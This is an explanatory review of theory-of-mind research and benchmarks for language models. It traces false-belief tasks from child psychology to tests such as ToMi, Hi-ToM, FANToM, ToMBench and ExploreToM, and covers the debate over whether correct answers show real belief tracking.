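# Theory-of-Mind Benchmarks for Language Models: Stating Beliefs and Using Them

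## What is theory of mind, and how is it tested?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these attributions in reasoning. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence now test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for it. Most of their tests are short stories, each followed by a question about what a character believes. Critics object that a right answer does not show that the model can use the belief to predict what the character will do, work with someone else or help a user.

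To illustrate the critics' concern, suppose a team moves its Thursday meeting from three o'clock to one and posts the notice in a channel that one member, Tom, has not opened since he went on leave. His colleague Priya asks her AI assistant, which can read the channel and see who has opened each message, whether Tom knows about the change. It correctly answers that he does not. She then asks it to write to Tom about his slides. It drafts a message asking him to have them ready for the start of Thursday's meeting but leaves out the new time, so Tom still expects a three o'clock start and will arrive two hours late. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* that a model that assumes others share its information may omit a message they need.

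### Where the idea comes from

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978). They defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched half-minute videotapes of a human actor in a cage who was trying to get bananas. The trainer froze each tape near its end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to unload heavy blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and that she assumed he knew how to get it. They conceded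 that this experiment could not settle the matter, because she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, or chosen what she would do herself in the actor's place.

Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, was among the commentators who worked out what a better test would need. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, retell the argument with a piece of chocolate. Suppose you know that the chocolate is in the basket, and you see someone looking for food. You could predict that they will look in the basket just because the chocolate is there, without thinking about their mind, since a true belief and the facts lead to the same prediction. If the person is wrong about where the chocolate is, you need to consider their belief to predict where they will look.

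The same holds for Tom. Before the change, the prediction "Tom will come at three" could be based on what Tom believes or just on the calendar. After the change, the calendar shows one o'clock, but Tom still thinks he is due at three.

### The false-belief task

A false-belief task tests whether someone can work out what another person thinks or will do when that person's belief no longer matches the facts. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first one in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave. While the character was away, the object was moved to a second place, and the children then had to point to where the character would look for it. Wimmer and Perner used two such stories. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds were right on both, compared with 57%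 of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

The version that most people know is the Sally-Anne task, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted from Wimmer and Perner's puppet play. They wanted a story simple enough for children with autism. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. Anne takes the marble from the basket and puts it in a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks:

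- Where will Sally look for her marble? (the belief question; the answer is the basket)
- Where is the marble really? (the reality question; the box)
- Where was the marble in the beginning? (the memory question; the basket)

The reality and memory questions are controls. A child who answers both correctly has followed the story, so if that child still says Sally will look in the box, the child probably has trouble understanding Sally's belief. The controls also help identify children who give the same answer every time, because no single location is right for all three questions. Wimmer and Perner had already found that forgetting explained few of the errors, since only about 20% of the four- to six-year-olds who made an error had failed to remember where the object was at first.

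Baron-Cohen and his co-authors found that autistic children had more trouble with the Sally-Anne task than other children of the same mental age. The result helped make the task a standard test of theory of mind and, over time, a standard definition of it. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe how passing Sally-Anne came to stand for being able to attribute a false belief, which in turn came to stand for having a theory of mind. Researchers then applied the same reasoning to language models.

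Bloom and German had objected to this equation long before. To pass, a child needs not only a theory of mind but also the ability to follow two characters, remember both locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no one's beliefs. A child can therefore fail for many reasons. Bloom and German considered success informative, which seems fair for a toddler or a chimpanzee but is much less obvious for a system that has read a great many versions of the story.

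### Orders of belief

People also have beliefs about beliefs, and researchers count how deeply these are nested. "Anne thinks the marble is in the box" is a first-order belief. "Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is a second-order belief. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a plain question about the facts as order zero and uses test questions up to the fourth order.

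A small change to the story gives the first-order question about Sally and the second-order question about Anne different answers. If Sally secretly watches through the keyhole while Anne moves the marble, Sally correctly thinks it is in the box. Anne, who did not notice her, thinks Sally thinks it is in the basket.

Children learn to answer second-order questions later. In *Mental files theory of mind*, Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017) asked children both kinds of question about the same story, in which a boy called Max doesn't see his marble being moved. The first-order question was what Max would say if asked where the marble was. The second-order question was what he would say if asked whether he *knew* where it was. The correct answer is that he would say yes, because he thinks he knows. Of 129 children between about three and seven, 70 got at least one first-order question right but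 failed the second-order question in both of the stories they heard. Adults have limits too. According to Premack and Woodruff, people become uncomfortable at about four steps.

### Language models and their tests

A language model is a very large neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools that let it take actions. It might read a calendar, send a message, and use the reply to decide what to do next. Priya's assistant acts as an agent if it sends the message to Tom itself.

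A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare models. Each item in *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has a story, a question and several answer options, only one of which is correct. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Accuracy has to be compared with the score from guessing, which averages 50% when each item has two options.

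Researchers can try to change a model's answers by changing the prompt, the text the model receives, or by fine-tuning the model. The best-known prompt change is chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Chen and colleagues tested ten models with and without it. Many newer models write out such reasoning without the instruction. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the numbers inside the network. Lu and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned small models on 3,200 theory-of-mind questions with their correct answers.

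### Stating a belief and using it

Two distinctions separate what Priya's assistant got right from what it got wrong. They come from different groups of researchers, and their boundaries differ.

Written tests of theory of mind can include explicit and applied questions. An explicit question asks for a mental state, while an applied question requires using that mental state to predict or judge behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks both kinds about the same two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The explicit question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The applied questions are whether she will pay or report the mould and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The story contains no word such as "sees" or "thinks", so the model has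 to infer that Mary can't see the crisps through the can. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) applies the same division to several other benchmarks.

By this standard, the classic Sally-Anne question, "Where will Sally look?", is an applied question, although it is called a belief question. Bloom and German mention that experimenters sometimes ask where Sally *thinks* the object is instead, and they treat the two wordings as versions of one task. With language models, it is safer to treat them as separate tasks.

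The second distinction, between literal and functional theory of mind, concerns what the model itself does. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) defines literal theory of mind as the ability to predict another's behaviour, including the beliefs and intentions behind it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose one's own actions well, given how a particular partner thinks and behaves. A partner is any other player, agent or person whose behaviour the model must take into account, including opponents. The paper also defines both abilities formally, using prediction errors for literal theory of mind and lost reward for functional theory of mind.

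In one example, the opponent in a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors plays Rock a hundred times in a row. The open-source models tested soon predicted that the next move would be Rock, but they kept choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often, when Paper would have won every round. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this split between prediction and action the knowing-doing gap.

An applied question is still a question about a story. A model that says Mary will pay for the crisps has used her ignorance to predict what she does, but it has made no choice of its own that affects Mary. On Riemer and colleagues' definitions that is literal theory of mind, and so is the answer to an explicit question. Functional theory of mind comes in only when the model has to act. In the office example the tests look like this:

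| Put to the assistant | Good response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does Tom know that the meeting has moved? | No | Literal theory of mind, explicit question |
| When will Tom turn up? | At three | Literal theory of mind, applied question |
| Tom turned up at three. Was that reasonable? | Yes, given what he knew | Applied question that calls for a judgement |
| Write to Tom about his slides. | A message that includes the new time | Functional theory of mind |

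The assistant passed the first test and failed the last. Priya never asked the two questions in between, so nobody knows how it would have answered them.

A good action does not prove that the model inferred its partner's belief, either. An assistant that put the time and place in every message would have informed Tom without considering what he knew. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since their definition of functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of the partner's mind. To test whether a model adapts to its partner, the task must therefore include partners who call for different actions.

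Tests for people have mostly not made these distinctions. Riemer and colleagues explain this by saying that we assume a person who can predict others will use the prediction when deciding what to do. Studies of children only partly support this assumption. Wimmer and Perner continued their stories by saying that the character wanted either to mislead a rival or to help a friend find the object. Of the children who had correctly said where the character would search, 85% also reasoned from his false belief to work out where he would send the rival and where he would send the friend.

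Other experiments have separated the two. In a scenario that Huemer and colleagues take from earlier work, children learn that a rubber die is also an eraser. A puppet called Heinz, who doesn't know this, watches the die go into one box and an ordinary eraser into another. Most four- to six-year-olds correctly say that Heinz does not know the die is an eraser. But when asked where he will go to get an eraser, they choose the box with the die as often as the other one. Huemer and colleagues found that, among children who could handle first-order but not second-order beliefs, this difficulty largely disappeared if Heinz only heard where the die was, or if he saw it before the children learned it was an eraser.

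Children can also take account of what another person knows before they can pass the Sally-Anne task. Bloom and German describe a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds, who are too young to pass that task, saw an attractive toy put on a high shelf, sometimes with a parent in the room and sometimes without. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and point to the shelf if the parent had been away.

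## How are belief questions turned into benchmarks for language models?

To compare language models, benchmark builders need hundreds or thousands of new stories, each with a reliable answer key. A single Sally-Anne story yields only one right or wrong answer, and it probably appears many times in the models' training text. Some builders write the stories by hand, but most use a program, a language model or both.

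### Stories from a template

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, wrote a program that generates the stories of a benchmark called ToMi. It picks two characters, a room, an object and two containers at random and slots them into stock sentences. A story of this kind might run:

1. Omar entered the kitchen.
2. Nina entered the kitchen.
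3. The melon is in the crate.
4. Nina exited the kitchen.
5. Omar moved the melon to the cupboard.
6. Omar exited the kitchen.
7. Nina entered the kitchen.

The program gets the answers by tracking who is in the room. Anyone present learns where the melon is, and anyone absent keeps the belief they left with.

| After line | In the kitchen | Melon | Nina thinks | Omar thinks | Omar thinks Nina thinks |
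|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Omar, Nina | crate | crate | crate | crate |
| 5 | Omar | cupboard | crate | cupboard | crate |
| 7 | Nina | cupboard | cupboard | cupboard | crate |

The last row is the answer key. Nina has come back and seen the melon, so she will look in the cupboard. Omar had left by then, so he thinks she will look in the crate. He has a second-order false belief, although neither of them is wrong about the melon. If the story had stopped after line 5, Nina would have had a first-order false belief, like Sally's. If Omar had moved the melon before Nina left, everyone would have been right. The program generates stories and discards the surplus until it has equal numbers of these three types.

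It also adds noise. A third character may enter and leave, and a line such as "Omar dislikes the turnip" may appear anywhere in the story. ToM-bAbi, an earlier set of template stories, was so regular that a model trained on it could learn the sentence patterns without learning anything about belief.

*Neural Theory-of-Mind* (2022) tested large language models on ToMi with 1,861 questions, each with two options. Of these, 519 were about where an object was and 1,342 were about where someone thought it was. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored well below people, according to *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

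The stories and their answer keys had faults. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) points out that readers sometimes had to work out which room a container was in before they could think about anyone's beliefs. Adding a sentence such as "The cupboard is in the kitchen" fixed this. The answer key was also wrong for some second-order questions, and *Think Twice* (2023) uses a version with new labels. Second-order questions can easily be ambiguous. In the melon story, Nina finds the melon in the cupboard, but nothing in the text shows whether she knows that Omar saw it there, so "Where does Nina think Omar will look?" has no definite answer.

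### Adding more layers of belief

In ToMi, the right answer is always one of two containers. To get more possible answers and deeper nesting, He and colleagues created Hi-ToM. Each story has five characters, up to three rounds of moving objects, and one question for each order of belief from zero to four. There are 15 answer options, so guessing is right about 7% of the time, as Saxena and colleagues note.

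The characters in He and colleagues' Hi-ToM also mislead each other. In one story, five people leave a workshop one by one, and some of them move a pear before they go. Isabella, the last to leave, puts it in a red chest. Aiden, who left just before her, then tells everyone that it is in a blue drawer. Each story comes with a list of rules that determines who believes such a claim. Listeners accept it only if the speaker left the room after they did, because the speaker may then know more. Isabella left after Aiden, so she still thinks the pear is in the chest. Speakers also expect everyone to believe them, so Aiden thinks Isabella thinks it is in the drawer. These rules make the answers computable, but the test then partly measures how well a model applies unusual rules.

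He and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Standard accuracy counts each question separately. Joint accuracy gives credit for a question only if the model also answered all the lower-order questions about that story correctly. In June 2023, GPT-4 had a standard accuracy of 58% when it answered directly and 60% when it reasoned step by step. Its joint accuracy fell from nearly 100% at order zero to nearly 0% at order four.

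A question with four "thinks" in it may need fewer than four steps of reasoning, however. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called effective order. To calculate it, one finds the latest event that settles each layer of a nested question, then counts the different events. In the melon story, line 5 settles what Omar thinks. Line 3 settles what Omar thinks Nina thinks, since that was the last time the two of them saw the melon together. This second-order question therefore has an effective order of two. If Nina had stayed and watched the move with Omar, line 5 would have settled both layers, and the effective order would have been one.

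By this measure, only 36% of ToMi's second-order questions are fully second-order, and only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions are fully fourth-order. For 85% of those 120 questions, the right answer is also the answer to a lower-order question or the object's actual location. A model can therefore answer them correctly without following the whole chain of beliefs.

HopToM, a benchmark then built by You and colleagues, makes every layer depend on a different event. It has 1,000 such questions about 100 interactions, each told once as a narrative and once as a dialogue, and the model answers in its own words. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order questions. People got 33% right overall, but they saw only three stories and could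 not reread them while answering, so their score is a poor baseline for models that can refer back to the text.

### Stories and conversations written by language models

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) also criticized ToMi because it was often unclear what a character could perceive and there were no control conditions to show where a model went wrong. Tests written by psychologists were clearer, but there were few of them and models might have seen them in training.

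The BigToM benchmark starts from a template of causes and effects. A character wants something, does something and forms a belief, and then an event changes the situation. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, with one sentence per slot. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. The last sentence states either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't, and this alone determines which of the two answer options is right.

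Because each sentence fills a known slot, Gandhi and colleagues could recombine the sentences into 25 versions of each story, for 5,000 items in total. In some versions the question is what Noor believes, and in others it is what she will do. In a third kind, the reader is told what she does and must infer what she believes. In a control version, a musician starts playing and the milk stays as it was, which helps identify models that treat any event as changing the answer. When Gandhi and colleagues compared six models from 2023 with people, GPT-4 showed the human pattern across the conditions, though less reliably, and the other five did poorly. GPT-4 had also written the sentences, so the test was not wholly independent of it.

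The narrator of a story can reveal the answer to a belief question. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) give the example of a story that mentions that Carlos did not see something and so does not know where the apple is. People in a conversation rarely say this explicitly, so their benchmark, *FANToM*, consists of 256 conversations, written by an earlier OpenAI model, in which people come and go. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever.

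Kim and colleagues turn each fact of this kind into six types of question:

- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (in the model's own words)
- The same question, with two options to choose from
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? (a list of names)
- Does David know the correct answer? (yes or no, repeated for each person)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (a list of names)
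- Does Sally know it? (yes or no, repeated for each person)

All six depend on knowing who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. The wrong answers to the belief questions are written to share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so that a model that relies on matching words will choose the wrong one. When a model answers in its own words, a program grades the answer by measuring whether it is closer in meaning to "Kailey does not know the breed" or to "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever."

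The strictest score gives credit only if a model gets every type of question about a fact right. People, who answered three of the six types, did this for 87.5% of the sets they saw. GPT-4 scored 26.6% in June 2023, even with step-by-step reasoning, and 14.8% when Kim and colleagues ran it again in October. But it had scored about 90 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions about who had a piece of information, so a benchmark made up only of those questions would have put it close to people. Kim and colleagues call this kind of partial success "illusory theory of mind."

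*OpenToM* (2024) returned to narratives and made them longer. It has 696 narratives, including 100 extra-long ones that average nearly 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chooses from given options to answer questions about how a particular character sees things. Some questions concern the physical world, such as where a character thinks an object is, and others concern psychological states. In *MuSeToM*, Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe OpenToM's characters as having beliefs about what other characters like, which template stories in the style of ToMi do not cover.

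### Beyond false beliefs

These benchmarks are mostly about who knows or believes what. Chen and colleagues designed ToMBench to cover much more of what psychologists mean by theory of mind. They took eight kinds of task from the psychological literature, including false beliefs, hints, persuasion and faux pas. From a published catalogue of theory-of-mind abilities, they selected the 31 that they could test in text. The eight tasks covered only 19 of these, so the team wrote extra items for the other 12. They wrote all 2,860 items themselves, in Chinese, to avoid material that models might have seen, and used GPT-4 to translate them into English.

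Twenty graduate students averaged 85.4% on the eight tasks. The best model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, reached 75.3%. It did better than the students on false beliefs, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the many similar stories in circulation. Their strictest test gives credit for a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly. On that test, the gap between GPT-4 and people widened from 10 to 16 percentage points.

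GPT-4 did badly on some items that people find easy. In one, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station without plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and bends to the ground. The possible answers for what it is imitating are a sunflower in the wind, someone smelling a rose, a windmill, and a robot picking something up. The two flower answers are wrong because Tinklo has never heard of flowers. People got 93% of such items right, while the two GPT-4 versions got 27% and 3% of the English ones.

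The broadest question-based test is *CogToM*, with 46 types of task and 8,513 items. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted most of the tasks from psychology, had GPT-5.1 write further examples, and had people check and label them. To keep a preference for, say, option A from raising a model's score, they ran each question five times with its four options in different orders and averaged the results.

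CogToM tested 22 models. The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80%. But on questions about what someone else can see or otherwise perceive, the median score across models was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. CogToM has no separate human score. People supplied the answer key, so a model's accuracy is how often it agrees with them.

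### Searching for stories that models fail

New benchmarks can quickly become easy for models. To address this, *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a given model gets wrong. It builds each story from actions such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling someone something in private. Each action has rules for how it changes the world and everyone's beliefs, so the program again produces the answer key as it writes the story. Characters can also watch in secret or be distracted by their phones, which the symmetrical rules of earlier benchmarks did not allow.

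There are far too many possible stories to try them all. The program uses A\* search, a standard method for finding a low-cost path, and at each step prefers to extend the unfinished story *s* with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

g(s) is the target model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The second term, h(s), estimates how hard it will be to finish the story the way the researcher wants, for example with a certain number of characters. The program samples random continuations, takes the share that do not meet the researcher's conditions, and multiplies it by a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the constant is 0.5. If the model answers 80% of the questions about one story correctly and 10% of its continuations fail the conditions, that story has a value of 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. If the model answers 30% correctly for another story and half of its continuations fail, that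 story has a value of 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The search continues with the second story because its value is lower.

Sclar and colleagues ran the search separately for each model and reported accuracy on first-order questions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 9% on its hardest set of stories, in which characters moved objects between containers and rooms. Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's open model, scored 0% on its own hardest set. On stories in which people mostly chatted in private, GPT-4o scored 77% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 75%. The low scores are partly due to the method, because the program selected stories on which the same model had already done poorly. The results show that such stories exist and are easy to find, but give little indication of how often a user would encounter one.

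Deep nesting did not make ExploreToM's stories hard either, since You et al. found that only 7% of its second-order questions are fully second-order. Sclar et al. themselves attribute the difficulty to models often losing track of where things were. StorySim, the generator introduced in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), is meant to separate this problem from theory of mind. It pairs a belief question, such as where Bob thinks Alice is, with a question that requires the same search through the story but doesn't mention anyone's thoughts. A model that fails both may be having trouble following events.

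### Asking for more than the answer

A model can also answer a question correctly while getting other beliefs in the story wrong. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that Alice moves from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model might correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly infer that Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob doesn't know about the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box. The usual question about where Bob will look would not reveal this error.

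OmniToM uses 895 stories from ToMBench but replaces the questions with two tasks. In the first, the model lists the facts of the story and what each character believes, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In the second, it labels such statements in seven ways, including whether a belief is true and whether it is private, shared or public. The reference answers contain 22,343 statements.

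Scoring a list is harder than scoring a choice between options. A judge, here GPT-5, decides which of the model's statements match the reference list. Precision is the share of the model's statements that match, and recall is the share of the reference statements that the model found. The score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the nine models tested on the lists, with 61.6 out of 100. Of the ten tested on the labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 86%. Models recovered the facts of a story more reliably than the beliefs of its characters, and the label for who has access to a piece of information was among their weakest.

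The 61.6 is somewhat uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 72.9 when Bawatneh and colleagues compared them with human ones for 21 stories. A different judge raised the models' scores by 14 to 19 points but hardly changed their order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. The ranking differs from the one on ToMBench's own questions about the same stories. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, came second at listing beliefs and last at answering the questions.

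MuSeToM, which borrows its stories from BigToM and OpenToM, tests whether a model can tell when someone has good reason to change their mind. For example, Noor believes the jug contains oat milk. She should change her mind if she tastes the foam and it is almond-like, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, since it may have nothing to do with her jug. For each of 2,415 cues, the model answers whether the belief should change and then picks the resulting belief. Chan and colleagues found that models often treated an eye-catching but weak cue as sufficient.

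### How current models score

The table gives the best recent score on each test that has one. "People" means a separate group of participants who took the test.

| Test | Best recent model | Score | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 85% | Bawatneh and colleagues; people from Chen and colleagues |
| CogToM | GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max | above 80% | – | Tong and colleagues |
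| Hi-ToM, step by step | GPT-6 Sol | 80% | – | You and colleagues |
| HopToM, all orders | GPT-6 Sol | 56% | 33%, without rereading | You and colleagues |
| MuSeToM, does the belief change? | MiniMax-M2.5 | 86% | 94% | Chan and colleagues |
| MuSeToM, what is the new belief? | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 75% | 94% | Chan and colleagues |

The two ToMBench figures are only roughly comparable because the model's score leaves out one of the eight tasks and averages by story. The low scores on FANToM and ExploreToM come from 2023 and 2024 models and are now out of date.

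Models now score so high on the older kinds of question that these questions can no longer distinguish good models from one another. Tong and colleagues averaged the accuracy of all 22 models on each CogToM question and separated the task types that earlier benchmarks had used from the new ones. Average accuracy on most of the older questions was between 90% and 100%, even though some of the models dated from 2023. Accuracy on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language was also high, mostly between 80% and 95%.

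Scores on Hi-ToM have risen from GPT-4's 60% in 2023 to 80%, but so few of its questions require the full chain of beliefs that the rise does not establish that models can now follow four layers of belief. On HopToM, GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of first-order questions correctly but only 32.5% of fourth-order ones. Even first-order questions are hard for some recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 got 69.5% of them right when it had to answer directly.

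### What the tests have in common

The text is fixed before the model answers, so no answer changes what happens next. ExploreToM uses a search to adapt its stories to a model, but the search ends before scoring starts. FANToM's conversations also stay the same however the model interprets them.

The model is also an observer. Kim and colleagues call it omniscient because it reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed. Its task is to separate what it has read from what she knows. It has no aims in the story, and no character has beliefs about it.

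Each question has one correct answer, even where people are less sure. The students agreed with the answer key only 70% of the time on ToMBench's persuasion stories. In MuSeToM, the correct answer can be that Noor's belief stays the same, although the almond milk carton might reasonably make her less certain.

Nearly all of these benchmarks measure accuracy, and some give credit only when the model answers several questions correctly. OmniToM uses F1 instead, which also compares the model's output with a reference. These scores count every mistake equally, whether or not it would matter to anyone. Chen and colleagues suggest going beyond such questions and testing models as agents in social situations.

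## Does a right answer show that the model tracked a belief?

A model that says Sally will look in the basket may have worked out what Sally believes, or it may have learned from the many similar stories in its training text that the answer is usually the object's original location. We can't tell which from one right answer, and researchers have argued since 2023 about what evidence would settle it.

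### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's changes

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, a 2023 preprint by Michal Kosinski, includes an unexpected-contents task, a false-belief task about a container with a misleading label. Sam finds a bag of popcorn that she can't see inside, and she reads its label, which says "chocolate". Kosinski had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complete sentences about the story and recorded the probability it gave to each word. It gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% as what Sam would see on opening the bag, and "chocolate" 99% as what she believed was in it. Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds. A later version, published in the journal PNAS in 2024, compared 11 models. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in that version, which Hu and colleagues describe as comparable to six-year-olds.

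Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and these models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests they give to children.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the same stories. After each change Sam has no reason to believe the label, but GPT-3.5 still expected her to:

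| Change to the story | Why Sam should not believe the label | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | She can see the popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend whom she believes has told her it is popcorn | She already knows | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She already knows | 87% |

GPT-3.5 was inconsistent about the transparent bag. When the prompt said Sam was delighted with her find and left a sentence about what she loves eating to be completed, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. An accidental double space in the prompt made "chocolate" the likelier word.

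Ullman also changed a Sally-Anne-style story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. When asked about Mark instead of John, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark had put it in the box himself. A model that has only learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place would make this mistake.

Ullman thinks a handful of failures can outweigh many successes, and compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261. The machine's average score is excellent, but it has probably memorised the easy answers. Ullman also rejects Kosinski's dilemma, even for future models that pass every variation. We judge minds by how they produce behaviour as well as by the behaviour itself, which is why nobody takes a recording of "have a nice day" as a sincere wish.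 A test can therefore be good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, since children receive far less language than a model does and probably work differently.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned these examples into a larger test. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. Every story in Kosinski's preprint involved a false belief, so the team added stories in which the label is correct. They also applied up to four of Ullman's changes to each original story. GPT-4 answered 75% of the resulting 183 questions correctly, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, answered 79%. Scores fell on the altered stories.

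Shapira and colleagues also compared two sets of stories about moved objects. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories but 52% on ToMi stories that experts had altered, for instance by leaving out or repeating information, even when second-order questions were excluded. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, and no model did well on all of them. They concluded that the models had some ability but relied partly on shallow cues.

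### Better scores and fairer comparisons

Other results from the same period were much more favourable. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues gave models and people several psychological tests. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that GPT-4 beat people at irony, but warns that the tests came from earlier work and were probably in its training data.

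Strachan and colleagues also gave people altered stories like Ullman's. People did worse on them than on the originals, though still better than the models. So the changes are less trivial than Ullman's title suggests, and a model's failure on them needs to be compared with human scores.

A failure may also have little to do with beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step to find out where models went wrong. Models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Stating such implications outright removed many of the errors. A model that doesn't infer from "transparent" that she can see the popcorn lacks a fact about plastic bags, but it may still be able to infer what people believe from what they see.

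More recent models still answer correctly after most of the changes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested seven of the changes with two new stories each, since the original stories might be in the training data. A Claude model that reasoned before answering got full marks on the ten stories for five of the changes. With its reasoning switched off, it got 70% of the marks on those ten. In one story, Jake put toys in a shoebox and wrote "nike shoes" on it himself. The model wrongly answered that he would believe the label, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

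No model got full credit on any of the four stories for the other two changes, though GPT-5 earned partial credit on two. These stories make the moved object visible by using transparent containers or by putting it *on* something instead of *in* it. In one, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude's reasoning summary classified this as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such stories require picturing the scene. The summary fits Ullman's suspicion equally well, because the model matched the story to a familiar type and gave the usual answer. Fourteen stories are too few to decide between these explanations.

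### Matching answers and matching the computation

Hu and colleagues argue that the two camps partly disagree about what "having" theory of mind means. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by some mental procedure f, while a model sees the same action and infers M′ by a procedure f′. One can then ask two things:

- Does M = M′? (Do the model's answers match people's?)
- Does f = f′? (Does the model compute them in the same way?)

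Most of the favourable evidence concerns answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered stories, which researchers use to test whether the computation differs, so both can be correct. A stricter claim is that f is itself a theory, meaning that the model represents how beliefs and desires cause actions and reasons backwards from an action to its likely causes. Psychologists disagree about whether even people always do this. People may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or judge directly from visible cues.

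If a model's answers match people's on a wide range of questions, it is reasonable to expect them to match on similar questions, and that is enough for some uses. But matching answers are a poor basis for predicting how the model will answer in unfamiliar situations, because a model can get the tested cases right by a method that fails elsewhere. Evidence that the model and people use the same computation would support these wider predictions, including which mistakes they would share.

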